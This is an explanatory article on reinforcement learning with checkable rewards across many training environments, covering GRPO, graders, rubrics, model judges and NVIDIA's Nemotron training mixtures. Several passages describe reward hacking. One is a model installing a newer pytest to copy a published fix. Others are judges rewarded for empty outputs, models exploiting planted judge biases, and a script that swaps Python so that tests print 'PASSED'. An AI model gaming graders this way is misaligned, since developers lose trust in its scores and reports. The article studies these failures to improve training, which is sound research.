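# Reinforcement learning across many environments with checkable rewards: one objective or many niches?

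## Training by reinforcement, and the question about evolution

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program by letting it act, scoring what it did, and adjusting it so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Since late 2024, AI companies have used it on a large scale to train language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants. Much of this training uses exercises that a computer can mark, such as mathematics problems with known answers or programming tasks with tests. A single training run can now mix thousands of these exercises, and different kinds use different scoring methods, so it is not obvious whether a run pushes the model towards one objective or many separate ones. The answer affects how we should expect the finished model to behave in situations it wasn't trained on, and people often look for it by comparing training with biological evolution.

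### One step of training

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of text, teaching it to predict the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. Pretraining gives the model broad knowledge and the ability to continue almost any text, but no particular tendency to solve problems or follow instructions. Developers then usually train it on worked examples before starting reinforcement learning.

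In a reinforcement step, the model receives a problem and writes several complete attempts at it, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. A program scores each attempt. The training algorithm then changes the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that attempts scoring above the group's average become a little more probable and those below it a little less. Researchers call this method group relative policy optimization, or GRPO. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes such a run with 32 questions per step, 16 attempts at each, and 10,400 steps. If 4 of the 16 attempts at a problem reach the right answer, the update makes the text of those four more probable and the text of the other twelve less probable. Nobody shows the model a correct solution, so it learns only from the differences between its own attempts. If all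 sixteen succeed or all fail, the model learns nothing from that problem, and some developers drop such problems from the batch.

The *policy* is the model under training, seen as a rule that gives a probability to each possible response or action. A *rollout* is one complete attempt at a task. It may be a page of algebra or hundreds of actions in which the model opens files, runs commands and reads the results. The *grader* is whatever turns a rollout into a number, called the *reward*. An *environment* is a set of tasks, the tools the model may use and the grader that scores its attempts.

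*DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) gives the example of planning a three-day trip from Hangzhou without repeating a city, hotel or restaurant, and with a spending limit on the second day that depends on the price of that night's hotel. The tools are functions that look up hotels, restaurants, attractions and transport in a database. A Python function checks the plan against the constraints. The task is convenient for training because a plan that meets all the constraints takes a long search to find but is easy to check. DeepSeek's software generated 1,827 environments of this general kind. The *mixture* of a run is the set of environments in it and the share of tasks drawn from each.

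### From one preference score to many graders

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the method behind the forerunners of ChatGPT. About 40 contractors ranked alternative responses to the same prompt, and the researchers trained a second model, the reward model, to predict which response the contractors would prefer. Its output, a single number, was the reward for stories, summaries and factual questions alike, so the training had one clear objective. However, the model being trained got worse at some standard tests of reading comprehension and translation. Ouyang and colleagues reduced these declines by mixing in further updates on pretraining text.

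In September 2024 OpenAI announced o1, a model that writes out a long chain of reasoning before answering. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), o1 kept improving as the company used more computation for reinforcement learning. It solved 74% of the problems on a qualifying exam for the USA Mathematical Olympiad, against 12% for the earlier GPT-4o. OpenAI did not explain in the announcement how it scored the attempts.

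Two months later, the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory, released a fully public method. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) called it "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*, and the name stuck. They kept the older set-up but replaced the reward model with a checking function, which gave 10 points to a response that passed the check and none to any other. Others had already done this for mathematics alone. Lambert and colleagues added a second domain, instructions that a program can check, and used roughly 30,000 prompts in all. Adding the old reward model's score to the new reward made the results noisier. The gains were modest. The smallest model's score on a test of grade-school mathematics rose from 84.3% to 87.6%. In an early sign of the difficulty of training on many domains, they also found that a better score in the trained domain did not guarantee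 a better average across all their tests.

DeepSeek took checked rewards much further in January 2025, when it trained a model called R1-Zero using only rule-based rewards for correct answers and for marking off its reasoning in the required format. Accuracy on the 2024 olympiad qualifier rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. DeepSeek avoided learned graders for the reasoning tasks because models tend to exploit them during long training runs. Researchers call this *reward hacking*, which means earning reward in a way the environment's designers did not intend. R1-Zero mixed languages while reasoning and was weak at ordinary writing. For the full R1 model, DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language, although its own tests showed that this slightly lowered performance. It also added learned graders for helpfulness and safety in the last 400 steps of the final stage. So the best-known early success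 of verifiable rewards already combined several graders, and at least one of them made the model worse by the standards of the others.

The range of tasks in a single run has grown much wider since. The chip maker NVIDIA used to train its language models on different tasks in separate stages, but began training on all of them at once with *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025). Developers hope that variety will produce general ability, and *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) describes the growing diversity of environments as what currently defines reinforcement learning at the frontier. In *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), from the electronics company Xiaomi, each training step uses 1,568 tasks from coding, general professional work, visual design and cybersecurity. The model makes 16 attempts at each task, so each update uses about 25,000 attempts. Tests score the coding tasks. In cybersecurity, the model must trigger a particular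 known bug, and the grader compares the resulting crash with the original bug report. For open-ended design, part of the reward comes from comparing the finished pages with one another.

In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek reports that it left the training algorithm essentially unchanged and that better and more varied tasks and environments account for "essentially all of the observed gains". Instead of training on everything in one run, some developers train a separate copy of the model in each domain and combine the copies afterwards (*To Mix or To Merge*, 2026).

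### The argument from evolution

Reinforcement learning resembles evolution in that both act on behaviour and its results. Natural selection preserves genes whose carriers leave more surviving offspring, and reinforcement strengthens whatever inside the model led to rewarded behaviour. Neither process installs a motive directly, so either can favour any internal mechanism that produces the right behaviour.

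On the usual account, natural selection optimised a single quantity, reproductive fitness, for billions of years. It gave animals many separate drives, such as hunger, fear, lust and attachment to their young, but no general desire to maximise their fitness. Humans also have curiosity and a concern for status. Each of these drives tended to promote fitness in the conditions where it evolved, and each persists when the conditions change. For example, people have sex using contraception, and they eat more sugar than is good for them.

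People disagree about what this implies for language models. Some argue that if evolution's single criterion produced a bundle of drives, training on reward should do the same, and the model need not pursue reward itself. On this view, a varied mixture of environments should fragment the model further, since a proof checker and a judge of web design reward different things. The model would end up with a collection of habits, each tied to the circumstances in which it was rewarded.

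Others expect AI training to turn out differently from evolution. Our distant ancestors had no concept of fitness, so they could not have pursued it. A language model's pretraining text describes reinforcement learning, and the model can reason about how someone is likely to score a task. Researchers use the term *reward-seeking* for the motive to work out what the grader will reward and act on that, instead of simply doing the task. This motive may earn reward in every environment, whereas a habit that suits one environment earns reward only there. If so, training on a varied mixture of environments could favour reward-seeking over the specialised habits.

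The idea that evolution had one objective, which both sides rely on, is weaker than it sounds, because what raises an animal's fitness in a drought is different from what raises it in the mating season. Fitness is a common unit for very different successes, and reward works in much the same way. It is a number in every environment, but in one it stands for passed tests and in another for a judge's opinion of a page. Calling this one objective or thousands doesn't tell us what the resulting creature or model will be like. Biologists' models of selection across several habitats may be a closer comparison than the claim that evolution optimised one thing.

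### Two readings of a mixed run

On the first reading, training on a mixture maximises one weighted sum of rewards, in which each environment's average reward is multiplied by its share of the mixture. Suppose that half the tasks are coding and a fifth are office work. A change to the model that raises the average coding reward by 0.04 and lowers the average office reward by 0.05 adds 0.02 to the total and subtracts 0.01. The total rises by 0.01, so on this reading training favours the change despite the loss in office work. The formula in *MiMo-V2.6* fits this description well enough, since it is a single average over tasks drawn from the union of all the datasets and is used to update a single set of weights.

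On the second reading, training adapts one model to many niches. In biology, a *niche* is a habitat with its own selection pressures, and here it is an environment with its own reward. Other details of the procedure fit this reading better. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA routes the rollouts from each environment to that environment's verifier or reward model. GRPO then compares a rollout only with other attempts at the same task, so it never weighs a good web page against a correct proof. The instructions and tools also often indicate the type of task, so the model could in principle learn to behave differently for each.

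The two readings do not strictly exclude each other. If a model could change its behaviour in one environment without affecting its behaviour in any other, the policy with the highest weighted sum would be the best policy for each environment taken separately, and the shares in the mixture would make no difference to where training ought to end up. Real models are not like this, because all the environments update the same network. Training in one environment can improve performance in another (*transfer*) or damage it (*interference*). When NVIDIA trained *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), using all 21 environments together gave stable gains, while using a single one caused severe regressions on other benchmarks, which rules out complete isolation between environments.

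The two descriptions can therefore be tested by measuring how much the environments affect one another. If training is better described as maximising a weighted sum of rewards, changing the environments' shares of training should change which ones the model does better in where they conflict. If it is better described as filling separate niches, skills and habits should mostly stay in the environments where the model acquired them, and the shares should matter less. A *trait* is a recognisable feature of rollouts, such as checking one's work. A trait that raises reward in a few environments and then appears in all of them would be hard to explain with niches.

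### The objective of the process and the goal of the model

Whether the training process has one objective is a separate question from whether the trained model has one goal. People who argue from evolution often conflate the two. An objective is part of the training procedure, so one can look for it in the update rule and the mix of training environments. A goal, if the model has any, is an outcome the model keeps steering towards across many situations, changing its methods as needed. Finding one takes experiments on the model's behaviour.

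Whether training has one objective or many does not settle whether the resulting model has one goal or many. Evolution is usually described as having one criterion, yet it produced creatures with many drives. Similarly, showing that a mixed run maximises a weighted sum of rewards would not show that the model wants to maximise anything. It is also conceivable that a model trained against a thousand unrelated graders would develop the single goal of scoring well on whichever grader is present, rather than a separate habit for each.

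Behaviour in one environment often fits either kind of model. In one case Xiaomi published, the model had to repair a bug in an old version of pytest, a tool for testing software. It installed a newer release and looked in its code for a fix, which can earn the reward without the model working out the repair. Xiaomi counts this as reward hacking. The model may have picked up a narrow habit of looking for published fixes because that earns reward in repair tasks. Plenty of human programmers do the same with no thought of being graded. Or the model may have learned that only the tests counted, in which case one would expect it to look for similar shortcuts when designing a web page or filling in a spreadsheet. To tell these apart, one would have to watch the same model in an environment where looking up a fix is useless but the grader still has a weakness to exploit.

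## What an environment contains and how it computes a reward

Whether a model earns any reward for looking up a published fix depends on details of the environment, such as whether the model can reach the internet and what the grader examines. The *task* is the request the model receives. The *starting state* is what exists before the model acts, such as a folder of code or a set of mailboxes. The *tools* are the actions open to the model, and the *harness* is the software around the model that gives it tools, messages and limits. A *stopping rule* ends the attempt, and the grader then scores it.

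These parts vary a great deal between environments. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (Mehta and Chen, 2026) describes five environments from the data company Surge AI. Training on each one improved an NVIDIA model in that environment's domain. In one, the model works inside a simulated company with mail, chat, a calendar, tickets and files, for at most 200 turns or three hours. In another, it answers questions about a PDF, which it can page through, enlarge and search, for at most 20 turns. A third has no tools, and the model writes a single response.

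The wording of a task can change what the model has to learn. In a calendar environment built by the company Turing, agents succeeded about 90% of the time when the task named the exact calendar identifiers and about 40% of the time when the same tasks were described in ordinary language, according to the Agentic AI Foundation's *Training agents for real-world tasks with OpenEnv* (2026).

### One software task, from request to reward

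SWE-Gym is a public collection of programming tasks from projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) checked its tasks and trained a small model on some of them. One task concerns moto, a Python library that imitates Amazon's cloud services so that programmers can test their code without using the real ones. A user reported that moto raises no error when a program tries to remove a permission that doesn't exist, whereas Amazon's service raises a ResourceNotFoundException.

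The starting state is a container, an isolated computer system run in software, holding moto's code from before the repair. Zhang and colleagues removed the project's later history so that the model could not read the repair there. The harness gives the model the user's report and up to 80 tool calls. The model reads files, runs commands and edits the code, and its combined edits are called a *patch*.

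The grader then runs tests that moto's developers wrote when they fixed the problem, which the model has never seen. Some of these tests failed on the old code and must now pass. Others already passed and must still pass, to check that the model's change hasn't broken something else. The reward is 1 if every test passes and 0 otherwise.

The small model tried this task eight times and scored 0 each time. One hidden test required the exact error message "No policy is associated with the given resource.", which the report had not mentioned. Zhang and colleagues had two stronger models write fixes that followed the report but worded the message differently, and both fixes failed. When the researchers added the message to the request, the small model passed in seven of eight attempts.

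The extra sentence also determines whether the model can learn from the task. A rollout's *advantage* is its score minus its group's average, so in a group of eight zeros every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing. In a group with seven passes and one failure, the average would be 0.875, so each pass would have an advantage of +0.125 and the failure one of −0.875.

### Checking an answer

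In mathematics the grader can be simpler. It extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with a stored answer as text, as a number or with algebra software. Similar checks work on other outputs. In one environment for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, the model acts as an office assistant with 26 tools, and the grader compares the resulting databases with the correct ones. In another, the model summarises a document in a prescribed data format. NVIDIA rewarded only the format, so an inaccurate summary could still earn full reward.

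An answer checker tests whether a response's answer matches the stored one, not whether the reasoning is sound, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a proof. Its usual error is the *false failure*, in which a grader rejects a correct response. The opposite error, in which a grader accepts an incorrect response, is called a *false pass*.

*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of grader errors. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) found that at least 99% of the mathematics answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct, but the checkers accepted only 86% to 93% of correct answers on average. On general science questions, they accepted 35% to 58% of correct answers. The paper also found that wrongly rejecting correct answers is a particular problem with stronger models. In a separate audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. *TinyV* (2025)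 identifies ordinary words in the answer as the main cause of wrong rejections.

Many of these errors have trivial causes. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) tested checkers on rewritten answers that were mathematically identical to the stored ones. Four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of them, and a final full stop or a line break caused most of the rejections. The audit also found that one checker wrongly accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more.

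### Running tests

Unit tests check a program's behavior only in the cases somebody thought to test. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from flipt, a project whose developers had added a cache (a store of recent results). The tests covered only what happens when the cache fails, so a version that never stored anything and always reported failure would have passed.

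Such false passes are common. Zhang and colleagues showed that 26.1% of 1,854 distinct patches that passed SWE-Gym's tests broke something that had worked before. They could not determine the status of another 37.3%. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) strengthened the tests of SWE-bench Verified, a widely used benchmark, and the stronger tests rejected 19.78% of the patches that had passed.

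The moto task shows that tests also produce false failures, and in tasks from GitHub these are at least as serious as false passes. Of the 2,001 SWE-Gym tasks whose tests Zhang and colleagues judged, 55% had a test that rejected reasonable fixes. Dan and colleagues repaired or removed 480 of the 731 tasks in SWE-Bench Pro, which has the same format but is a benchmark, not a training set. In 141 of the 480, the main defect was a test that depended on something missing from the instructions, and in 247 it was in the grading software or the container.

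A bad test can also train the model to do something nobody asked for. In one task from pandas, a data-analysis library, the model must add a warning about an outdated feature. The hidden test accepts only the pandas developers' wording, which isn't in the request. In one group of eight attempts, every attempt added a warning. Two happened to reproduce the developers' sentence and passed, while four failed only because of their wording. The training update therefore made the model more likely to reproduce that sentence. Models that Zhang and colleagues trained on 512 audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two benchmarks than models trained on 512 unaudited tasks of similar difficulty.

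A model may also be able to tamper with the grader. Dan and colleagues found that if the tests run in the container where the model has been working, a script can replace the Python program with one that prints "PASSED". The score is then 1 even though none of the project's code has changed. They now copy only the patch into a fresh container and test it there. Mehta and Chen also grade in a fresh container.

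### Scoring a rubric

Medical advice and office work rarely have a single right answer or a set of tests. A *rubric* lists separate criteria for grading each task, and a language model usually decides which ones a response meets. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) was an early attempt to use rubrics to extend reinforcement learning beyond checkable answers. Gupta and Joshi report that its method scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a collection of 5,000 health prompts with expert rubrics, when the rubric writers had reference answers, and 32.0 when they did not.

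Others have since trained on much more of this material. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) describes training on 4,000 of the HealthBench prompts, with another language model as the main judge. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues used 12,519 medical and 19,806 science prompts in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Surge AI's rubrics cover long professional and personal requests, and questions about business documents.

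In the usual formula, each criterion has a weight, and the reward is the weight of the satisfied criteria divided by the total weight of all criteria. A criterion can also describe a fault, and the response earns its weight by avoiding that fault. Partial credit gives the model something to learn from when no attempt is perfect. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026) gives the example of two responses, one meeting 28 of 30 criteria and the other 15, which would both get 0 under all-or-nothing grading.

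Mehta and Chen add a bonus for meeting every criterion:

reward = (c + w·a) / (1 + w)

Here c is the share of criteria met, a is 1 if the response meets all of them and 0 otherwise, and w is the size of the bonus, set to 0.5. A response that meets eight of ten criteria gets a reward of 0.8 / 1.5, or about 0.53. Meeting a ninth adds about 0.07, for a reward of 0.60, and meeting the tenth adds 0.40, for a reward of (1 + 0.5) / 1.5 = 1.

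The bonus can reverse the direction of an update. Suppose that a group has four attempts, which meet eight, eight, nine and ten criteria.

| Criteria met | Reward without bonus | Advantage | Reward with bonus | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 (two attempts) | 0.80 | −0.075 | 0.53 | −0.13 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.90 | +0.025 | 0.60 | −0.07 |
| 10 of 10 | 1.00 | +0.125 | 1.00 | +0.33 |

Training makes the attempt with nine criteria slightly more probable without the bonus, but less probable with it. The responses and the judge's decisions are identical in both cases, so the difference comes from the formula.

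A rubric doesn't measure qualities its writers left out. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical and science rubrics and had strong judges compare it with the original model. Judges using the rubrics preferred the trained model, but those without them preferred the original, on 78.4% of prompts according to Gupta and Joshi. The trained model's responses were more complete but less accurate and less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the rubrics mostly rewarded the presence of particular content, which encourages longer answers with more claims.

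### Asking a model to judge

A judge with a reference answer works much like an answer checker but accepts differences in wording. In Surge AI's chart-reading environment, a model compares the final answer with an expert's answer, which is often a range of acceptable values. A response that offers two alternative values scores 0.

Without a reference, the reward depends on the judge's own assessment of quality. For the chat training of *Nemotron 3 Nano*, NVIDIA first trained a judge to compare two responses and score each for helpfulness from 1 to 5. The model being trained writes 16 responses to a prompt. Comparing every pair would take 120 comparisons, so NVIDIA arranges the responses in a circle and compares each one with the next. A response's basic reward is the average of its scores from its two comparisons. This reward measures the judge's assessment of the response and depends partly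 on which two responses it was compared with.

Model judges tend to accept too many wrong answers. On one set of mathematics problems that Gupta and Joshi discuss, a model judge passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and failed 16.2% of the right ones. A rule-based checker passed none of the wrong answers and failed 10.4% of the right ones. Some model judges err the other way, including one reward model that passed only 2.0% of wrong answers but failed 39.2% of right ones.

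Judges still make mistakes when they grade a rubric one criterion at a time. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority vote of three stronger models. On medical rubrics, GPT-5 wrongly credited 4.4% of all criteria and wrongly denied 3.0%. The cheaper GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 10.3% and wrongly denied 6.8%, and on science rubrics it wrongly credited 19.8%. A small open model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, wrongly credited 37.1% of the medical criteria. *RubricEval* (2026) tested judges on single criteria from instruction-following tasks, and GPT-4o scored 55.97% on the harder half. Gupta and Joshi report that eighteen judges ranged from about 56% to 85% on that half, on a measure where guessing would give 50%.

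Mahmoud and colleagues also examined cases where judges gave too much credit. In 36% of them, the criterion had several parts and the response met only some. In another 35%, the judge gave credit for something not stated in the response. In the rest, the judge accepted a related idea in place of the required one. The proportions were similar for the weak and strong judges, though the weak judge made about seven times as many errors.

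Researchers have found that judges can also approve responses that contain no answer, even a single colon. In Gupta and Joshi's summary, Llama-3-70B approved such symbols and empty openings about 81% of the time, and GPT-4o did so 15% of the time. In one training run with a judge of this kind, 94% of the model's outputs became the words "Thought Process:". A response may also just claim to have met the requirements. Mehta and Chen tell their judge that such claims are not evidence, and show their judges only the final answer or the final state, never the model's reasoning.

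According to Gupta and Joshi, whether the model can exploit a reward error matters more than how often the error occurs. In one experiment, researchers reversed the rewards on 40% of mathematics questions, and the model still reached 72% on a standard test, compared with about 76% with correct rewards. In another, a checker gave false passes for the word "python", and the trained model solved 0.6% of the problems, compared with 85.6% with a sound checker.

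*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that models learned to exploit six of the eight biases planted in their judges, after between 68 and 478 training steps, but not the other two. A grader's error rate before training can therefore be a poor guide to its error rate later. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, the share of newly credited medical criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With a stronger judge, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

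### Rewards without a common unit

The same reward can reflect different levels of achievement under different graders. A reward of 0.6 is impossible in the moto task, where a patch either passes or fails. Under Mehta and Chen's rubric formula, it means the response met nine out of ten criteria. In their simulated company, it can mean the model met six out of ten requirements and changed nothing it should have left alone.

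A score of 0 is just as ambiguous. In a software task, an empty patch and a good repair with the wrong error message both score 0. In the simulated company, a model that meets every requirement but also causes an unrequested side effect scores 0, and one that meets 80% of the requirements with the same side effect scores −0.05. *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) used a grader for general questions that gives 0 for a wrong answer and −0.5 if it finds no final answer.

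Developers therefore have to choose how to scale rewards from different environments relative to each other. Yin and colleagues trained a model on a mixture of mathematics, where a correct answer earns 1, and conversation, where a reward model scores the whole response. They divided the conversation scores by 20 to bring them closer to the scale of the mathematics rewards. Nothing about mathematics or conversation requires dividing by 20, and dividing by 10 would have made every difference between two conversation scores count twice as much. If the objective of a mixed run is a weighted sum of rewards, choices like this one are part of that objective.

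### What shared interfaces standardise

Developers can connect thousands of such environments to one training program because the environments share an interface. NVIDIA's NeMo Gym, which the company used for *Nemotron 3 Nano*, divides the work among three kinds of server. An agent server runs the rollout, a model server supplies the model's text and token probabilities, and a resource server computes the reward. The training program can treat a mathematics problem and a banking conversation alike because each produces a rollout and a numerical reward.

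OpenEnv, an open-source project, standardises how a training program interacts with an environment. The program calls `reset` to start an attempt and `step` to submit an action, and it can request the current `state`. Each step returns what the model can now observe, a numerical reward and whether the attempt is over. Some environments also offer their tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common format for connecting models to software.

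Each environment defines the available actions, what the model can see and what earns reward. In OpenEnv's version of the word game Wordle, an action is a five-letter guess, and the model gets at most six guesses per attempt. A calendar environment needs different actions and a different test of success, but the training program calls the same functions in both.

The interface also provides no way to check whether a reward reflects the intended skill. The Agentic AI Foundation describes an environment in which the model had to write code that draws a pelican on a bicycle. Checks on the picture's structure rewarded bicycle-like shapes even though the model had not learned to draw the bird.

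In another project, a model learned to paint in watercolour by writing code. When the software that rendered or scored a picture failed, the environment returned a reward of 0, the same as for a bad painting. Sergio Paniego, one of OpenEnv's maintainers, changed the environment to return no value in those cases and left the affected attempts out of the group, so the model was no longer penalised for a broken server.

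## How many environments are put into one training run

Once environments share an interface, developers have to decide which ones to include in a run, how often to draw tasks from each, and in what order. NVIDIA's decisions are the easiest to follow because the company has published them for four models: Nemotron 3 Nano (December 2025), Nemotron 3 Super (April 2026), Nemotron 3 Ultra (June 2026) and Nemotron 3.5 Super (October 2026).

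The number of environments in a run depends on what counts as an environment. NVIDIA counts all tasks that share the same tools and grader as one environment. Prime Intellect, a company that builds open training software, counts each task separately in *Scaling Agentic RL* (2026), so its "365,000+ environments" are about 365,000 tasks from 23 collections.

For each NVIDIA model, the table describes the joint stage, when the model trained on many environments at once. A *curriculum* is a rule for ordering tasks by difficulty. The batch sizes for Super and Ultra come from two NVIDIA training guides, *Multi-Environment RLVR (Stages 1.1–1.3)* and *Nemotron 3 Ultra*.

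| Model | Environments | Tasks × attempts per update | Curriculum | Separate stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron 3 Nano | 9 | 128 × 16 = 2,048 | Easy to hard within each domain | Preference training |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 21 | 256 × 16 = 4,096 | Similar to Nano's | Software engineering, preference training |
| Nemotron 3 Ultra | Not stated | 512 × 16 = 8,192 | Same as Nano's | None before the training of specialists |
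| Nemotron 3.5 Super | Not stated | 512 × 16 = 8,192 | Difficulty measured first, rule not stated | None before the training of specialists |

### Nano's joint stage

*NVIDIA Nemotron 3* reports that NVIDIA abandoned separate stages because joint training was more stable, less prone to reward hacking and better overall, while separate stages often made the model worse at something it could already do. As with Super, training Nano on one environment alone lowered its scores on other benchmarks, often permanently, according to *Nemotron 3 Nano*. These reasons all concern what the model learns, not how much compute training takes. The evidence for them is thin because NVIDIA shows scores on many benchmarks rising together during the joint run but no matched run in stages, so the size of the advantage is unknown.

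Nano's training was also only partly joint. After supervised training, NVIDIA ran the joint stage, then a separate stage in which a model judge scored chat responses, then a second joint stage.

The nine environments held about 350,000 tasks, distributed very unevenly. There were 135,000 multiple-choice science questions and 121,000 competition mathematics problems, but only 690 office tasks and about 1,000 banking conversations. The rest were 49,000 instruction-following tasks in two environments, 22,000 programming problems, 12,000 questions about long documents and 9,000 summaries in a prescribed format.

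NVIDIA fixed each domain's share of every batch. If it had drawn tasks at random from this pool, an office task would have come up about once in four updates. NVIDIA has not published the shares, but if the nine environments had equal shares, each would supply about 14 of the 128 tasks in an update. The model would then see every office task within about 50 updates and every science question within about 9,500. With a fixed share, a small environment's tasks therefore repeat often, which gives the model more opportunity to learn the peculiarities of those tasks and their grader.

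NVIDIA also kept at most 50 unit tests for each programming problem, to save grading time, and cut off attempts at about 49,000 tokens. A cut-off attempt would normally score 0 even if the model was close to the right answer, so NVIDIA left these attempts out of the update and found that this improved results on reasoning benchmarks.

### How the difficulty schedule works

GRPO learns only from groups of attempts with mixed results, so a task is most useful when the model sometimes solves it. If the model succeeds half the time, the attempts in a group of sixteen will almost never all have the same result. At a success rate of 90%, all sixteen succeed in 19% of groups, and at 99%, in 85% of groups. Likewise, on a hard task with a success rate of 5%, all sixteen fail in 44% of groups.

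Before training Nano, NVIDIA ran the starting model on every task and recorded its *pass rate*, the share of attempts that succeeded. It removed the tasks that the model always solved. The remaining tasks went through the following procedure:

1. For each domain, set a target pass rate, which starts high.
2. Fill the domain's share of the batch with tasks drawn from a bell curve around the target, so that most have a pass rate near the target and a few are easier or harder.
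3. Shuffle the tasks from all domains together and update the model.
4. Lower the target slightly and repeat, so that it falls in a straight line over the course of training.
5. When the model stops improving, measure the pass rates again with the best version so far and build a new schedule.

Suppose the target starts at 80% and falls to 20% over 100 updates. Halfway through, most tasks would be ones the starting model solved about half the time. The model has improved by then, so it probably solves them more often. Lowering the target compensates for this improvement and keeps more groups mixed. The pass rates become less accurate as the model changes, so it makes sense to measure them again.

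NVIDIA compared this schedule with random sampling, keeping each domain's share the same. With the schedule, the model learned steadily in several domains, but with random sampling it was biased toward easier tasks and did not learn the harder ones effectively. This is better evidence than NVIDIA offers for joint training, because the two runs differed only in how tasks were sampled within each domain.

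One weakness of the schedule is that a pass rate depends on the grader as well as the task. The moto repair, whose hidden test required an error message that nobody had mentioned, would look like a very hard task with a pass rate of zero. A schedule that moves towards low pass rates will probably also move towards tasks whose graders reject correct work. Such a task only wastes computation if no model can pass it, but one that a model can pass by luck, such as the pandas warning, will teach it something irrelevant.

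### Why Super had separate stages

For Super, NVIDIA expanded the joint stage to 21 environments and 37 datasets. The additions included formal proofs, puzzles, work in a computer terminal and two kinds of safety task. One penalised needless refusals, and the other tested resistance to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a model to ignore its safety training. The joint stage had three parts with different blends of data, each continuing from the model that the previous part produced. According to the guide to *Nemotron 3 Super*, three more parts followed, two on software engineering and one on preferences.

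NVIDIA trained software engineering in a separate stage because it judged that slow software tasks would hold up the faster environments. A full software task takes much longer than a mathematics problem, and the attempts need more room for text. Generating attempts was already the larger part of the work, using 72 of the 109 machines in one published configuration. The separate stage also let NVIDIA choose batch sizes and length limits to suit software tasks. NVIDIA did not report that software engineering conflicted with the other skills.

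The joint stage still included a shorter form of software repair, in which the model writes a patch in one step. NVIDIA also found a way to train on long tasks, such as web search and terminal work, with less compute. It took recordings of stronger models doing these tasks, picked out steps where the next action of the model being trained was uncertain, and rewarded that model for choosing an action similar to the recorded one. This saves computing time because the whole task doesn't have to be run, but it can also give the model a different objective, since the reward is for matching an expert's action at one step rather than for finishing the task.

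NVIDIA used the separate preference stage to improve how the model follows instructions and interacts with users, and added a length penalty to make its responses less wordy. NVIDIA also used preferences during the joint stage, through a judge that compares pairs of responses.

NVIDIA used some prompts in the joint stage to train a "low-effort" mode, in which the reward depended on both the correctness of an answer and the number of tokens used. These prompts covered mathematics, science and competitive programming, and at first made up 2% of the total. NVIDIA later dropped the programming prompts and reduced the share to 1%.

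To save more time, the machines that generate attempts did not wait for each update to finish. They could receive new weights in the middle of an attempt, so its beginning and end might come from different versions of the model. The model was then trained partly on choices it might no longer make. NVIDIA limited the gap between versions to one update because larger gaps can reduce accuracy.

### Bringing the stages back together

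For Ultra, NVIDIA trained software engineering and chat in a joint stage with mathematics, science, safety, search, office work and terminal tasks. It also varied the harnesses so that the model would not depend on one set of tools or one message format. This decision was also made to improve learning, since supporting several harnesses takes more engineering work than supporting one.

Even this stage had two phases with different data, the first lasting about 128 updates and the second about 50. In the second phase, NVIDIA raised the length limit from 49,152 to 65,536 tokens and reduced the weight of a penalty on long answers from 0.25 to 0.08. Its training guide gives no reason for the division. The lower penalty weight means that the reward changed as well as the tasks, because a long correct answer loses less for its length in the second phase.

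The joint stage drew roughly 91,000 tasks over about 178 updates of 512 tasks each. At 16 attempts per task, that is nearly 1.5 million rollouts. By the time NVIDIA launched Ultra, it had released 2 million tasks in 55 environments across the Nemotron series. Even if the joint stage never repeated a task, it used less than 5% as many tasks as the public collection contained.

Adding environments also reduces each one's share of an update. If 55 environments shared Ultra's 512 tasks equally, each would supply about nine per update, compared with 14 for each of Nano's nine environments. NVIDIA quadrupled the batch between the two models, but the number of environments it had available grew faster. It says that as environments multiply, each domain contributes less to an update, its learning signal weakens and the domains become harder to balance. For this reason, NVIDIA trained specialists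 after the joint stage. One of them trained on long software tasks, the heaviest software work, in a separate run with a limit of 196,608 tokens.

NVIDIA explicitly described the joint stage for Nemotron 3.5 Super as a combination of checked rewards and preference rewards, but *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* does not give a reason for combining them. The combination weakens the idea that preference training has to come last, although NVIDIA also trained a specialist on preferences afterwards.

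NVIDIA refreshed the data and measured task difficulty before training. One new environment has 2,847 training problems from past programming olympiads and gives a reward of 1 only for full marks. Another asks the model to find evidence in American companies' financial filings, and its designers used each question's measured difficulty to assign it to supervised training or reinforcement learning. The length limit rose from 80,000 tokens to 128,000. The version that NVIDIA continued with had gone through 120 updates, or about 61,000 tasks.

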